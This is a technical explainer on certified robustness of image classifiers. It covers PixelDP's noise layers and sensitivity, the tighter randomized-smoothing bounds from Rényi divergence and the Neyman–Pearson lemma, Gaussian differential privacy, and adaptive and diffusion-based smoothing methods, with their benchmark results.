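Call the early part of a network $g$ and the rest $h$, so that the undefended scores for an image $x$ are $h(g(x))$. PixelDP adds noise $z$ between the two parts:

$$A(x)=h\big(g(x)+z\big).$$

Every run of the network draws new noise, with an independent value for each number that $g$ outputs. The amount of noise depends on how far a change to the image can move the output of $g$, which is the sensitivity

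$$\Delta_{p,q}=\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|_q}{\|x-x'\|_p}.$$

Here $p$ is the norm that limits the attacker, and $q$ is the norm that the noise mechanism requires: 1 for Laplace noise and 2 for Gaussian noise. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and a *construction attack size* $r_0$, the size of attack for which the network should satisfy $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy. An attack of size $r_0$ can move the output of $g$ by at most $\Delta r_0$, so the formulas for the two mechanisms become

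$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt2\,\Delta_{p,1}\,r_0}{\varepsilon}\ \text{(Laplace)},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\Delta_{p,2}\,r_0\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\ \text{(Gaussian)}.$$

Most results below use Gaussian noise with $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a sensitivity of 1, which makes $\sigma$ about 2.54 times $r_0$.

One noise layer is enough because $h$ receives only the noisy values, so the post-processing property gives the final scores the same privacy guarantee. The network $h$ can therefore have any number of layers of any kind, and nobody has to calculate its sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues compare this with earlier defences that used randomness without a theory of how much to add. One added noise to every layer, which is unnecessary. Others did not scale the noise to the sensitivity and added too little, and attackers broke them.

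The argument fails if any information about the image bypasses the noise. Many modern networks, including residual networks (ResNets), have *skip connections*, which carry values past one or more layers and feed them back in later. If a skip connection starts before the noise layer and ends after it, $h$ receives clean values as well as noisy ones. In the worst case, $h$ could depend only on the clean values, and the network would be as vulnerable as before. Skip connections that start after the noise layer are safe because they carry only noisy values. PixelDP can therefore protect ResNets as long as the noise comes before the first skip connection.

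A later layer can use the image a second time if the designer adds fresh noise to the second copy. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, show that two copies with Gaussian noise levels $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ give the same guarantee as a single copy with

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}},$$

even if the way the network processes the second copy depends on the first. Two copies with a noise level of 0.5 each count as one with a level of 0.35. A skip connection past the noise layer is a copy with $\sigma_2=0$. The combined noise level is then zero, and so is the certified attack size.

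### Where to put the noise

The simplest place for the noise is the image itself. In that case $g$ does nothing, and both $\Delta_{1,1}$ and $\Delta_{2,2}$ are 1.

The noise can also follow the first layer, which in most image networks is linear and multiplies the pixels by a matrix $W$ of weights. The sensitivity is then a norm of that matrix. Column $j$ of $W$ contains the effects of pixel $j$ on all the outputs, and an attacker with a limited 1-norm does most damage by changing only the most influential pixel. $\Delta_{1,1}$ is therefore the largest 1-norm of any column, and $\Delta_{1,2}$ is the largest 2-norm of any column. $\Delta_{2,2}$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix

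$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

has $\Delta_{1,1}=7$, $\Delta_{1,2}=5$ and $\Delta_{2,2}=\sqrt{45}\approx6.7$. A convolution, the usual first layer, slides a small grid of weights over the image and multiplies each pixel by every weight for its colour channel in turn. The column for a pixel therefore consists of all those weights and otherwise zeros.

Adding noise deeper in the network requires a bound on the combined sensitivity of the layers before it. The sensitivity of two layers in a row is at most the product of their sensitivities. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a sensitivity of 1, so moving the noise past it does not change the bound. With more layers, the product can be far higher than the true sensitivity. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and leaves its second input alone, and the next layer divides the first by 10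 again. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined sensitivity is 1, but the product of their sensitivities is 10, and a designer using it would add ten times too much noise. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values, does not seem to allow such bounds. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early for these reasons.

The last option is to leave the classifier unchanged and put the noise in a separate network in front of it, called an *auto-encoder*. An auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input, and engineers often use one to remove noise from images. If it contains a noise layer, its output is differentially private with respect to the pixels. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so anything the classifier computes from that output is also differentially private. The auto-encoder is much smaller than the classifier, so it trains much faster.

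Putting the noise in a separate auto-encoder made the ImageNet experiments feasible, because Lecuyer and colleagues could start from Google's trained version of Inception-v3, a network with 48 layers and 23 million parameters. They trained an auto-encoder with noise after its first convolution, placed it in front of Inception, and trained Inception for another 20,000 steps while keeping the auto-encoder fixed. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour images of objects in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they used a ResNet with noise after the first convolution. They had to remove a step that standardised each image, because it made the sensitivity depend on the image. This also raised the accuracy of the undefended networks.

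*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) replaces the auto-encoder with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many steps. The process starts from pure noise and steers the generator towards the input image. Each steering step adds fresh noise, which makes that step differentially private. The classifier receives the final, cleaner image.

### Keeping the sensitivity fixed during training

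Lecuyer and colleagues train the network with noise, using the original loss and a single noise draw for each training example. A certificate depends only on the noise at prediction time, but they found that training without noise gives almost no certified accuracy. Training with noise pushes the network to give the right class a high score at all the noisy points around an image, which raises the average score of that class and lowers the others.

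If the noise is added after one or more layers rather than to the image itself, training tends to increase the weights in those layers, because larger weights make the noise matter less. For example, if the first layer's weights grow a hundredfold and the next layer divides its inputs by a hundred, the noise has a hundredth of its former effect on the scores. But the sensitivity has also grown a hundredfold, so a noise level calculated for a sensitivity of 1 no longer gives the intended $\varepsilon$.

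PixelDP holds the sensitivity constant throughout training. For $\Delta_{1,1}$ and $\Delta_{1,2}$, it divides each column of the weight matrix by its norm. In the example above, dividing by the 2-norm turns the columns (3, 4) and (0, 5) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), so $\Delta_{1,2}$ becomes 1. For $\Delta_{2,2}$, it corrects the matrix after each training step to bring the largest singular value back to 1. The sensitivity of the layers after the noise doesn't need to be controlled.

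### From noisy runs to a certificate

PixelDP estimates the average scores by running the network $N$ times on the same image. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives the margin of error. With probability at least $\eta$, the true averages of all $K$ classes lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2K}{1-\eta}}$$

of the estimates. For 10 classes, 300 runs and $\eta=0.95$, the margin is 0.10, and halving it takes four times as many runs. In their conference slides, Lecuyer and colleagues calculate that it takes about 1,500 runs to identify the top of ten classes with 99% confidence when its lead is 0.1.

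PixelDP applies the robustness condition to the worst case, using the lower bound on the top label's average score and the upper bound on the runner-up's. The certificate is then correct with probability at least $\eta$, which the defender can bring as close to 1 as desired by adding runs. An attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate only by submitting the same image many times or by controlling the random numbers.

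Each repeated query to a database weakens the privacy guarantee, and anyone who could average 300 independently noisy counts from the same hospital would learn the true count quite accurately. PixelDP can average repeated runs because its estimated average does not need to be private. The exact average is stable because each single run is private, and the estimate only has to be close to the exact average.

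The scores can be the network's class probabilities (its *softmax* output), which Lecuyer and colleagues used in their main tests. Alternatively, each run can give 1 to the class with the highest probability and 0 to all others. These *argmax* scores led to higher certified accuracy but slightly lower accuracy under actual attacks. Certified accuracy was higher partly because argmax scores move the averages further apart. A class with a probability of 0.6 in every run has an average softmax score of 0.6, but its average argmax score is 1 because it has the highest probability each time.

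The other reason is that votes allow a tighter margin of error, the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes in a series of trials. Suppose there are ten classes, all 300 runs vote for the same one, and the defender wants a certificate for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ with 95% confidence.

| Interval | Winner, at least | Any other class, at most | Winner needs | Result |
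|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | fails |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.33 | passes |

The robustness condition answers yes or no for one attack size, but PixelDP can also find the largest size that passes for a given image. The network's noise level is already fixed, so the formula for Gaussian noise gives

$$r=\frac{\sigma\,\varepsilon}{\Delta_{p,2}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}} .$$

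Any pair of $\varepsilon\le1$ and $\delta$ that satisfies the robustness condition certifies the prediction for the corresponding $r$, even if the designer used different values to set the noise. Increasing either value increases $r$ but makes the condition harder to meet, so the best pair depends on the scores. The reimplementation of PixelDP in the AIJack software library tries values of $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.3 in steps of 0.001, uses binary search to find the largest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies the condition for each, and keeps the largest resulting $r$. With Laplace noise, $\delta$ is zero and no search is necessary. If $p_1$ is the lower bound on the top class's score and $p_2$ is the upper bound on the runner-up's, the condition holds for every $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac12\ln(p_1/p_2)$, and $r$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

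For a network with $r_0=0.1$, and so $\sigma\approx0.254$, the unanimous vote in the table gives a certificate of 0.137 with the Clopper–Pearson interval. The best pair is $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta\approx0.22$. Perfect average scores of 1 and 0 would raise the certificate only to 0.145, which is 0.57 times $\sigma$, because the formula for Gaussian noise is valid only up to $\varepsilon=1$. With this method, a defender who wants to certify against larger attacks has to add more noise, however confident the network is.

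### Computing time

PixelDP barely slows training. On the CIFAR-10 network, a training step took at most 0.66 seconds, up from 0.65 seconds without the defence. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is much slower because it has to attack every training image at every step.

Prediction takes more computation. On the same network, a single run took 0.01 seconds, 100 runs took 0.13 seconds and 1,000 runs took 1.23 seconds. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a certificate typically needed about 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds, or 42 times as long as an ordinary prediction. About 25 runs were enough to find the top class without certifying it, and these took three times as long as an ordinary prediction. A defender who needs certificates only to measure certified accuracy can certify the test images and use 25 runs per image afterwards. A system that acts only on certified predictions typically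 needs about 300 runs for each image.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

The noise also makes the classifier less accurate on unattacked images. The table shows this accuracy for networks with Gaussian noise against 2-norm attacks, all with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The noise levels in the second column follow from the formula.

| Construction attack size $r_0$ | Noise level σ | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
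|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 77.5% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | – | 93.3% | 73.4% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.54 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 11% |

How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the task. At $r_0=0.1$, it falls by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, 8.5 on CIFAR-10, 9.2 on ImageNet and 16.2 on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-100 is almost twice that on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size and the network has the same design. At $r_0=1.0$, the MNIST network does little better than guessing among the ten digits.

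### Certified accuracy

More noise lowers the accuracy on unaltered images but makes larger certificates possible, so the best network depends on the size of attack that the defender expects. On ImageNet, the network with $r_0=0.1$ had a certified accuracy of 59% for 2-norm attacks smaller than 0.09. The noisier network with $r_0=0.3$ had a certified accuracy of 40% for attacks of up to 0.2. The slides by Lecuyer and colleagues give more values for what appear to be the same two networks, labelled there by their approximate noise levels:

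| ImageNet network | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_0=0.1$ | 68% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| $r_0=0.3$ | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

The certified accuracy of the less noisy network drops from 59% to zero between 0.09 and 0.1 because even its most confident predictions cannot be certified against larger attacks. This limit is lower than the theoretical 0.145, probably because the margins of error are wider with 1,000 classes and a limited number of runs. Lecuyer and colleagues summarise their results as 60% certified accuracy for attacks of up to 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which slightly overstates the ImageNet result.

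The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. The network with $r_0=0.03$ had the highest certified accuracy for attacks of up to 0.03, and the one with $r_0=0.1$ was best from there to 0.14, close to its theoretical limit. Beyond that, the network with $r_0=0.3$ did better.

Much of this limitation comes from the analysis. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) called the existing guarantees loose and gave a tighter one for Gaussian noise. With it, the paper certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with a 2-norm of less than 0.5.

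For attacks limited in the 1-norm, a designer can use either Laplace or Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 at $r_0=0.1$, Laplace noise gave 90.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 73% certified accuracy at an attack size of 0.19, compared with 88.9% and 65.4% for Gaussian noise. At $r_0=0.3$, Gaussian noise gave a certified accuracy 1.5 points higher throughout. The Gaussian certificates of 0.19 exceed the limit of 0.145 for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, so this comparison probably used other settings. Laplace noise is a poor choice against 2-norm attacks because its formula then requires $\Delta_{2,1}$, which is $\sqrt n$ for noise added directly to an image with $n$ pixel values.

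### Weak guarantees in the ∞-norm

PixelDP's certificates for ∞-norm attacks are much smaller than those of other certified defences of the time. One difficulty is calculating the sensitivity, because the worst ∞-norm attack on a linear layer moves every pixel by the full amount, up or down, and $n$ pixels allow $2^n$ combinations. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore use upper bounds such as $\sqrt n\,\Delta_{2,2}$, which may be larger than the true sensitivity and so require more noise than the true sensitivity would.

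Even an exact sensitivity would not solve the problem, because an attack that changes all $n$ pixel values by $r$ has a 2-norm of $\sqrt n\,r$. An ImageNet picture at Inception's resolution has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so $\sqrt n$ is about 518. A certificate of 0.2 in the 2-norm therefore guarantees only 0.0004 in the ∞-norm, about a tenth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

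Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's certified defence, which uses optimisation instead of noise, reached 91.6% certified accuracy on MNIST for ∞-norm attacks of size 0.1. To match this through its 2-norm guarantee, PixelDP would have to certify attacks of size $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$, but its network with $r_0=0.3$ reached the same certified accuracy only at 0.19. Conversely, an ∞-norm certificate of 0.1 covers all 2-norm attacks only up to size 0.1, about half of what PixelDP certified. Wong and Kolter's method did not yet scale to large networks. On SVHN, their largest released model classified 79.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for PixelDP with $r_0=0.1$.

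Lyu and colleagues cite later proofs that a large family of noise distributions cannot avoid the factor of $\sqrt n$. Their own method uses a first noisy copy of the image to compute a mask that fades out irrelevant pixels, then applies the mask to the image before adding a second round of noise. This leaves an ∞-norm attacker fewer pixels to work with, so the second copy needs less noise. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points. The mask does not reduce the noise needed against a 2-norm attacker, who can concentrate the whole change on the pixels that remain.

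## Tighter guarantees from the same noise

PixelDP's formula for Gaussian noise never certifies an attack larger than 0.57 times the noise level σ, however confident the network is. That limit comes from the analysis, since two later analyses certify much larger attacks for the same network, noise and votes. Bai Li and colleagues published one in 2018. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the other in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which gave the method its common name. *Randomised smoothing* adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes.

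To compare the bounds, suppose the winning class gets a share $p_A=0.99$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B=0.01$, with the noise added directly to the pixels, so that the sensitivity is 1. About 300 unanimous votes would support these shares with 95% confidence, because $0.05^{1/300}\approx0.99$. The calculations below treat the shares as exact.

### Why the (ε, δ) bound is loose

PixelDP's robustness condition with $\varepsilon=1$ requires $0.99>7.39\times0.01+3.72\,\delta$, which allows $\delta$ up to 0.246. The formula for Gaussian noise then gives the certified radius:

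$$R=\frac{\sigma\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln 5.07}}\approx0.555\,\sigma .$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give a smaller radius, and the formula does not hold for larger ones.

Much of the loss comes from this formula, which rests on an approximate bound for the tails of the bell curve. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it demands far too much noise when $\varepsilon$ is small and that it cannot be extended to large $\varepsilon$. They replaced it with an exact calculation. If $\mu=r/\sigma$ is the attack size in units of the noise level, the smallest $\delta$ that holds for a given $\varepsilon$ is

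$$\delta=\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\Big)-e^{\varepsilon}\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. For PixelDP's usual setting of $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the old formula demands $\sigma=2.54\,r$. That much noise actually achieves $\delta\approx0.0011$, and $\sigma\approx1.33\,r$ would be enough for $\delta=0.05$.

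With the exact values of $\delta$, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of $1.32\,\sigma$ in the test case. The best choice is $\varepsilon=0$, where $\delta=2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$ is the most that the attack can change the probability of any event. The condition then becomes $0.99>0.01+2\delta$, which holds for $\delta<0.49$, so $R=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.745)\approx1.32\,\sigma$.

The rest of the loss comes from the condition itself, which divides the winning class's score by $e^{\varepsilon}$. This makes large values of $\varepsilon$ useless, even though they describe the noise best when one class is far ahead.

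### A bound from the Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept PixelDP's noise but measured its effect with the Rényi divergence instead of a pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$. An attack of size $r$ changes the noisy image's distribution by a Rényi divergence of $\lambda r^2/(2\sigma^2)$ at order $\lambda$. The network's later processing cannot increase this divergence, so the divergence also limits how much the distribution of votes can change.

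They then calculated how large a divergence an attack needs in order to change the winner. If the most common class differs between two vote distributions, the divergence between them is at least

$$-\ln\!\big(1-p_A-p_B+2M_\lambda\big),\qquad M_\lambda=\left(\frac{p_A^{\,1-\lambda}+p_B^{\,1-\lambda}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\lambda}} .$$

$M_\lambda$ is a kind of average of the two shares that lies close to the smaller one when they are far apart. An attack that causes less divergence than this cannot change the label, which gives

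$$R=\sup_{\lambda>1}\;\sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{\lambda}\ln\!\big(1-p_A-p_B+2M_\lambda\big)} .$$

In the test case, $1-p_A-p_B$ is zero and the best order is about $\lambda=1.4$. At that order, $M_\lambda\approx0.039$, the logarithm is about −2.55, and $R=\sigma\sqrt{2\times2.55/1.4}\approx1.91\,\sigma$. Unlike PixelDP's radius, this radius grows without limit as the votes approach unanimity.

The same argument applies to Laplace noise when attacks are limited in the 1-norm. With noise of scale $b$, the radius is $-b\ln(1-p_A+p_B)$, or $3.91\,b$ in the test case. PixelDP's formula gives $\tfrac{b}{2}\ln(p_A/p_B)$, or $2.30\,b$. Li and colleagues cite a proof that their 1-norm bound is the best possible for two classes.

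### The bound from the Neyman–Pearson lemma

The defender knows only that noisy copies of the original image $x$ get the winning label with probability at least $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues considered all networks that fit this description and found the one in which the label loses the most votes when the attacker adds a change $v$. They certify the label against $v$ only if it still wins in this worst case.

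Finding the worst network means choosing a region of image space for the winning label that has probability $p_A$ under noise centred on $x$ and as little probability as possible under noise centred on $x+v$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that this region should contain the points where the original noise density is highest relative to the shifted one. For two Gaussians of equal spread, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $v$. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat surface perpendicular to $v$, which makes the worst network a linear classifier.

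The rest is a calculation along one line. Under the original noise, the boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from the centre. The attack moves the centre $\|v\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations towards it, so the winner's new share is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A winner with 99% of the votes has $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$. It keeps at least 91% against an attack of size σ and at least 63% against one of size 2σ. By the same argument, a rival's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|v\|_2/\sigma)$. The winner stays ahead as long as the attack is smaller than

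$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

which in the test case is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}(2.33+2.33)=2.33\,\sigma$.

| Analysis of the same noise | Radius for shares of 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|
| PixelDP's formula | 0.555σ |
| PixelDP's condition with exact δ | 1.32σ |
| Rényi divergence | 1.91σ |
| Neyman–Pearson lemma | 2.33σ |

The theorem holds for any network, and it needs only a lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on its rivals' shares. Cohen and colleagues credit Levine et al. and Salman et al. with a later generalisation from votes to any average score between 0 and 1. An attack of size $r$ can change $\Phi^{-1}$ of such an average by at most $r/\sigma$.

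### In what sense the bound is tight

For every attack larger than $R$, some network has exactly the vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ on the original image and changes its label under the attack. So no formula that uses only these two shares can certify a radius larger than $R$. A defender who wants a larger radius needs a larger vote share for the winning label, more noise or more information about the network.

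For a linear classifier, the bound gives the true distance to the boundary. In the example from the first section, $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2-5$ gives the point (1.5, 0.5) a score of 1.5, and the point lies 0.30 from the boundary. Noise with $\sigma=0.3$ gives the score a standard deviation of $5\times0.3=1.5$, so the noisy point stays on the positive side with probability $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$. The certified radius is $0.3\times\Phi^{-1}(0.84)=0.30$, the same as the length of DeepFool's step. PixelDP's formula certifies a radius of only 0.087 with the same noise.

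Deep networks are not linear, so their true radius may be larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a PGD-style attack at $\sigma=0.25$. The attack found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified images and within twice the radius for 53%, so the true radius was at most twice the certified one for about half of the images. The test was inconclusive for the rest, because a stronger attack might have succeeded.

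The tighter bound also made larger noise levels worthwhile. PixelDP's ImageNet network with $\sigma\approx0.76$ had a certified accuracy of 40% at an attack size of 0.2. With $\sigma=0.5$, Cohen and colleagues reached 46% at an attack size of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5. They used a different network and many more noisy runs, so the bound does not account for the whole difference.

### Is privacy theory still needed?

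Cohen and colleagues renamed the method partly because their analysis "does not involve differential privacy". For a single round of Gaussian noise, the best bound comes from a classical lemma about statistical tests, so the proof doesn't need differential privacy. A newer form of differential privacy leads to the same result, however.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define privacy directly through such tests. An observer sees one output and must decide whether the input was $x$ or its neighbour $x'$. The observer can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, which is to answer $x'$ when the input was $x$, and a miss, which is to answer $x$ when it was $x'$. Fewer false alarms mean more misses. A computation satisfies *f-differential privacy* (f-DP) if, for every pair of neighbours, any test with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ has a miss rate of at least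 $f(\alpha)$. For Gaussian noise, the exact limit is

$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big),\qquad \mu=\frac{r}{\sigma},$$

and a computation with this limit has *μ-Gaussian differential privacy*. A single number, $\mu$, replaces the pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$.

Lyu and colleagues used this definition to recover the tight radius. They treated the network's vote as the observer's test, so the observer answers "altered" whenever a run's vote differs from the original winner. The false-alarm rate is then $1-p_A$, and the miss rate is the winner's share on the altered image. By the definition, that share is at least $G_\mu(1-p_A)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, the same expression that Cohen and colleagues derived from the worst-case network. Both proofs rest on the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

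PixelDP's bound was therefore loose because it summarised the noise with one unsuitable pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$. Dong and colleagues show that f-DP is equivalent to an infinite collection of such pairs. Each pair corresponds to straight lines that touch the curve $f$ from below, and lines that touch one part of the curve can be far from it elsewhere. In the test case, the right pair is $\varepsilon\approx2.71$ and $\delta\approx0.35$. By the privacy inequality in the 2006 definition, an attack of size 2.33σ can raise the combined share of all losing classes from 0.01 to at most $e^{2.71}\times0.01+0.35\approx0.50$, so the winner keeps half the votes. That definition gives the tight radius if the defender picks this pair and bounds the losing classes together.

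Such values give too little privacy for a database. Dong and colleagues call $\mu=0.5$ reasonably private and $\mu=1$ borderline. At $\mu=2.33$, an observer can keep both error rates near 12%. Certification still works at $\mu=2.33$ because the attacker has to turn a lead of 99 votes to 1 into a defeat, which takes a much larger change in the output than a detectable one. The classical noise formula was designed for strict privacy and fails in this range.

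The practical argument for privacy theory is *composition*, the rule behind the formula for combining two noisy copies of an image. Under Gaussian privacy, two steps with parameters $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ have a combined parameter of $\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}$, even if the second step depends on the result of the first. Twenty equal steps therefore have a combined $\mu$ only about 4.5 times that of one step, whereas the simplest rule for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs multiplies both values by twenty. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers noise added once, at a level fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover a defence whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

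### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

Lyu and colleagues used composition to certify their masking defence against ∞-norm attacks. A small network takes the first noisy copy of the image, with noise level $\sigma_1$, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the $n$ pixel values. The second step applies these weights to the image as a mask $w$, then adds fresh noise. An ∞-norm attack of size $r$ can move the masked image by at most $r\|w\|_2$ in the 2-norm, compared with $r\sqrt n$ for the full image, so the noise in the second step can be reduced from $\sigma_2$ to $\sigma_2\|w\|_2/\sqrt n$. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

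Suppose the defender wants the guarantee that ordinary smoothing gives with $\sigma=0.5$. Splitting the budget equally makes $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=0.71$. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixel values and sets the rest to zero, the noise in the second step falls by half, to 0.35. Averaging the two images then gives the important pixels a noise level of 0.32 instead of 0.5. If the mask keeps everything, the average has a noise level of 0.5, the same as ordinary smoothing, but takes more computing time.

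The gain depends on how much of an image is irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures at the edge of larger, unrelated photographs. At 96 × 96 pixels and $\sigma=1$, their method's accuracy on unattacked images was 56.3%, against 41.3% for the best competing method. Without the added background, a fixed mask did slightly better than their method at the two lower noise levels. When the task was to tell whether the mouth in a picture of a face was slightly open, certified accuracy at an ∞-norm radius of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3% at $\sigma=0.5$.

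Ordinary ImageNet photographs gave smaller gains:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy without attack, smoothing → adaptive | ∞-norm radius | Certified accuracy, smoothing → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.2% → 57.4% | 0.001 | 48.9% → 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% → 44.5% | 0.005 | 21.7% → 23.1% |

At $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy without an attack fell from 66.5% to 65.7%. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

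### Adaptive diffusion

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* extends the idea from two steps to many. It builds on *diffusion-denoised smoothing*, in which Carlini, Tramèr and others add noise to the image once, remove most of it with a single step of a pretrained diffusion model, and classify the result. The adaptive version instead guides the diffusion model towards the image over many noisy steps, each with its own $\mu$.

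The diffusion model sets the noise for each pixel as it runs, so the values of $\mu$ are not known in advance. A *privacy filter* handles this by fixing the total budget beforehand, at the value that corresponds to ordinary smoothing with noise level σ, and subtracting the amount each guided step uses. When the budget runs out, the guidance stops and the diffusion model finishes the picture without using the input again. The certified radius follows from σ and the vote shares as before.

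The ImageNet test used only 250 images, and the published certified accuracies are for a radius of zero. They count images whose correct label ranked first with statistical confidence, without requiring protection against an attack of any particular size.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
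| Adaptive diffusion, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

DensePure is an earlier method that denoises in several steps without guidance. "Five votes" means the method denoises each noisy picture five separate times and takes the majority label. At the two higher noise levels, adaptive diffusion beats DensePure by three and two images out of 250, too few to show an advantage. Most of the improvement over diffusion-denoised smoothing seems to come from repeated denoising and voting. The paper does establish that a long adaptive process can have a valid certificate.

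### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Since the radius formula is already the best possible for given vote shares, most recent gains have come from networks that classify noisy images better. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares several recent methods in the 2-norm. The table shows the highest figures from that comparison alongside the best from Cohen and colleagues (2019).

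| Attack size (2-norm) | ImageNet, 2019 | ImageNet, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 43% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 22% | 28.6% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 34.8% | – | – |
| 2.0 | 19% | 25.2% | – | – |

Other recent methods may do better, and Sun and colleagues tried only two noise levels on ImageNet, 0.5 and 1.0. All the 2025 figures except the one for ImageNet at 2.0 come from plain diffusion-denoised smoothing with a single noise level. On ImageNet, this method uses a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. The 2019 figures come from a ResNet-50, which is much smaller.

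The advantage shrinks as attacks get larger. On CIFAR-10 at an attack size of 1.5, diffusion-denoised smoothing reached a certified accuracy of at most 11.2%, below the 14% achieved in 2019, though it used a tenth as many noisy runs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes part of the decline at large radii to the diffusion model, which misestimates the noise and gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle such images raised certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

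Sun and colleagues predict a suitable noise level for each image instead of choosing one level for all images. An attacker could alter an image to change the predicted level, so they also apply randomised smoothing to the prediction, which gives a radius within which the level stays the same. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's own.

On ImageNet, this method had a certified accuracy of 60.6% for perturbations of size 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. These figures are 9% to 17% higher, in relative terms, than those of an earlier method that also adapts the noise, but a network with a single noise level of $\sigma=0.5$ did better at all three sizes. At 2.0, however, the adaptive method still certified 17.0%, while the network with $\sigma=0.5$ certified nothing. The method also weakens the argument that adaptive defences need privacy theory, since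 its proof uses the limit on how fast $\Phi^{-1}$ of an average score can change rather than a composition theorem. Composition remains the more general tool when a defence has many steps that depend on one another.

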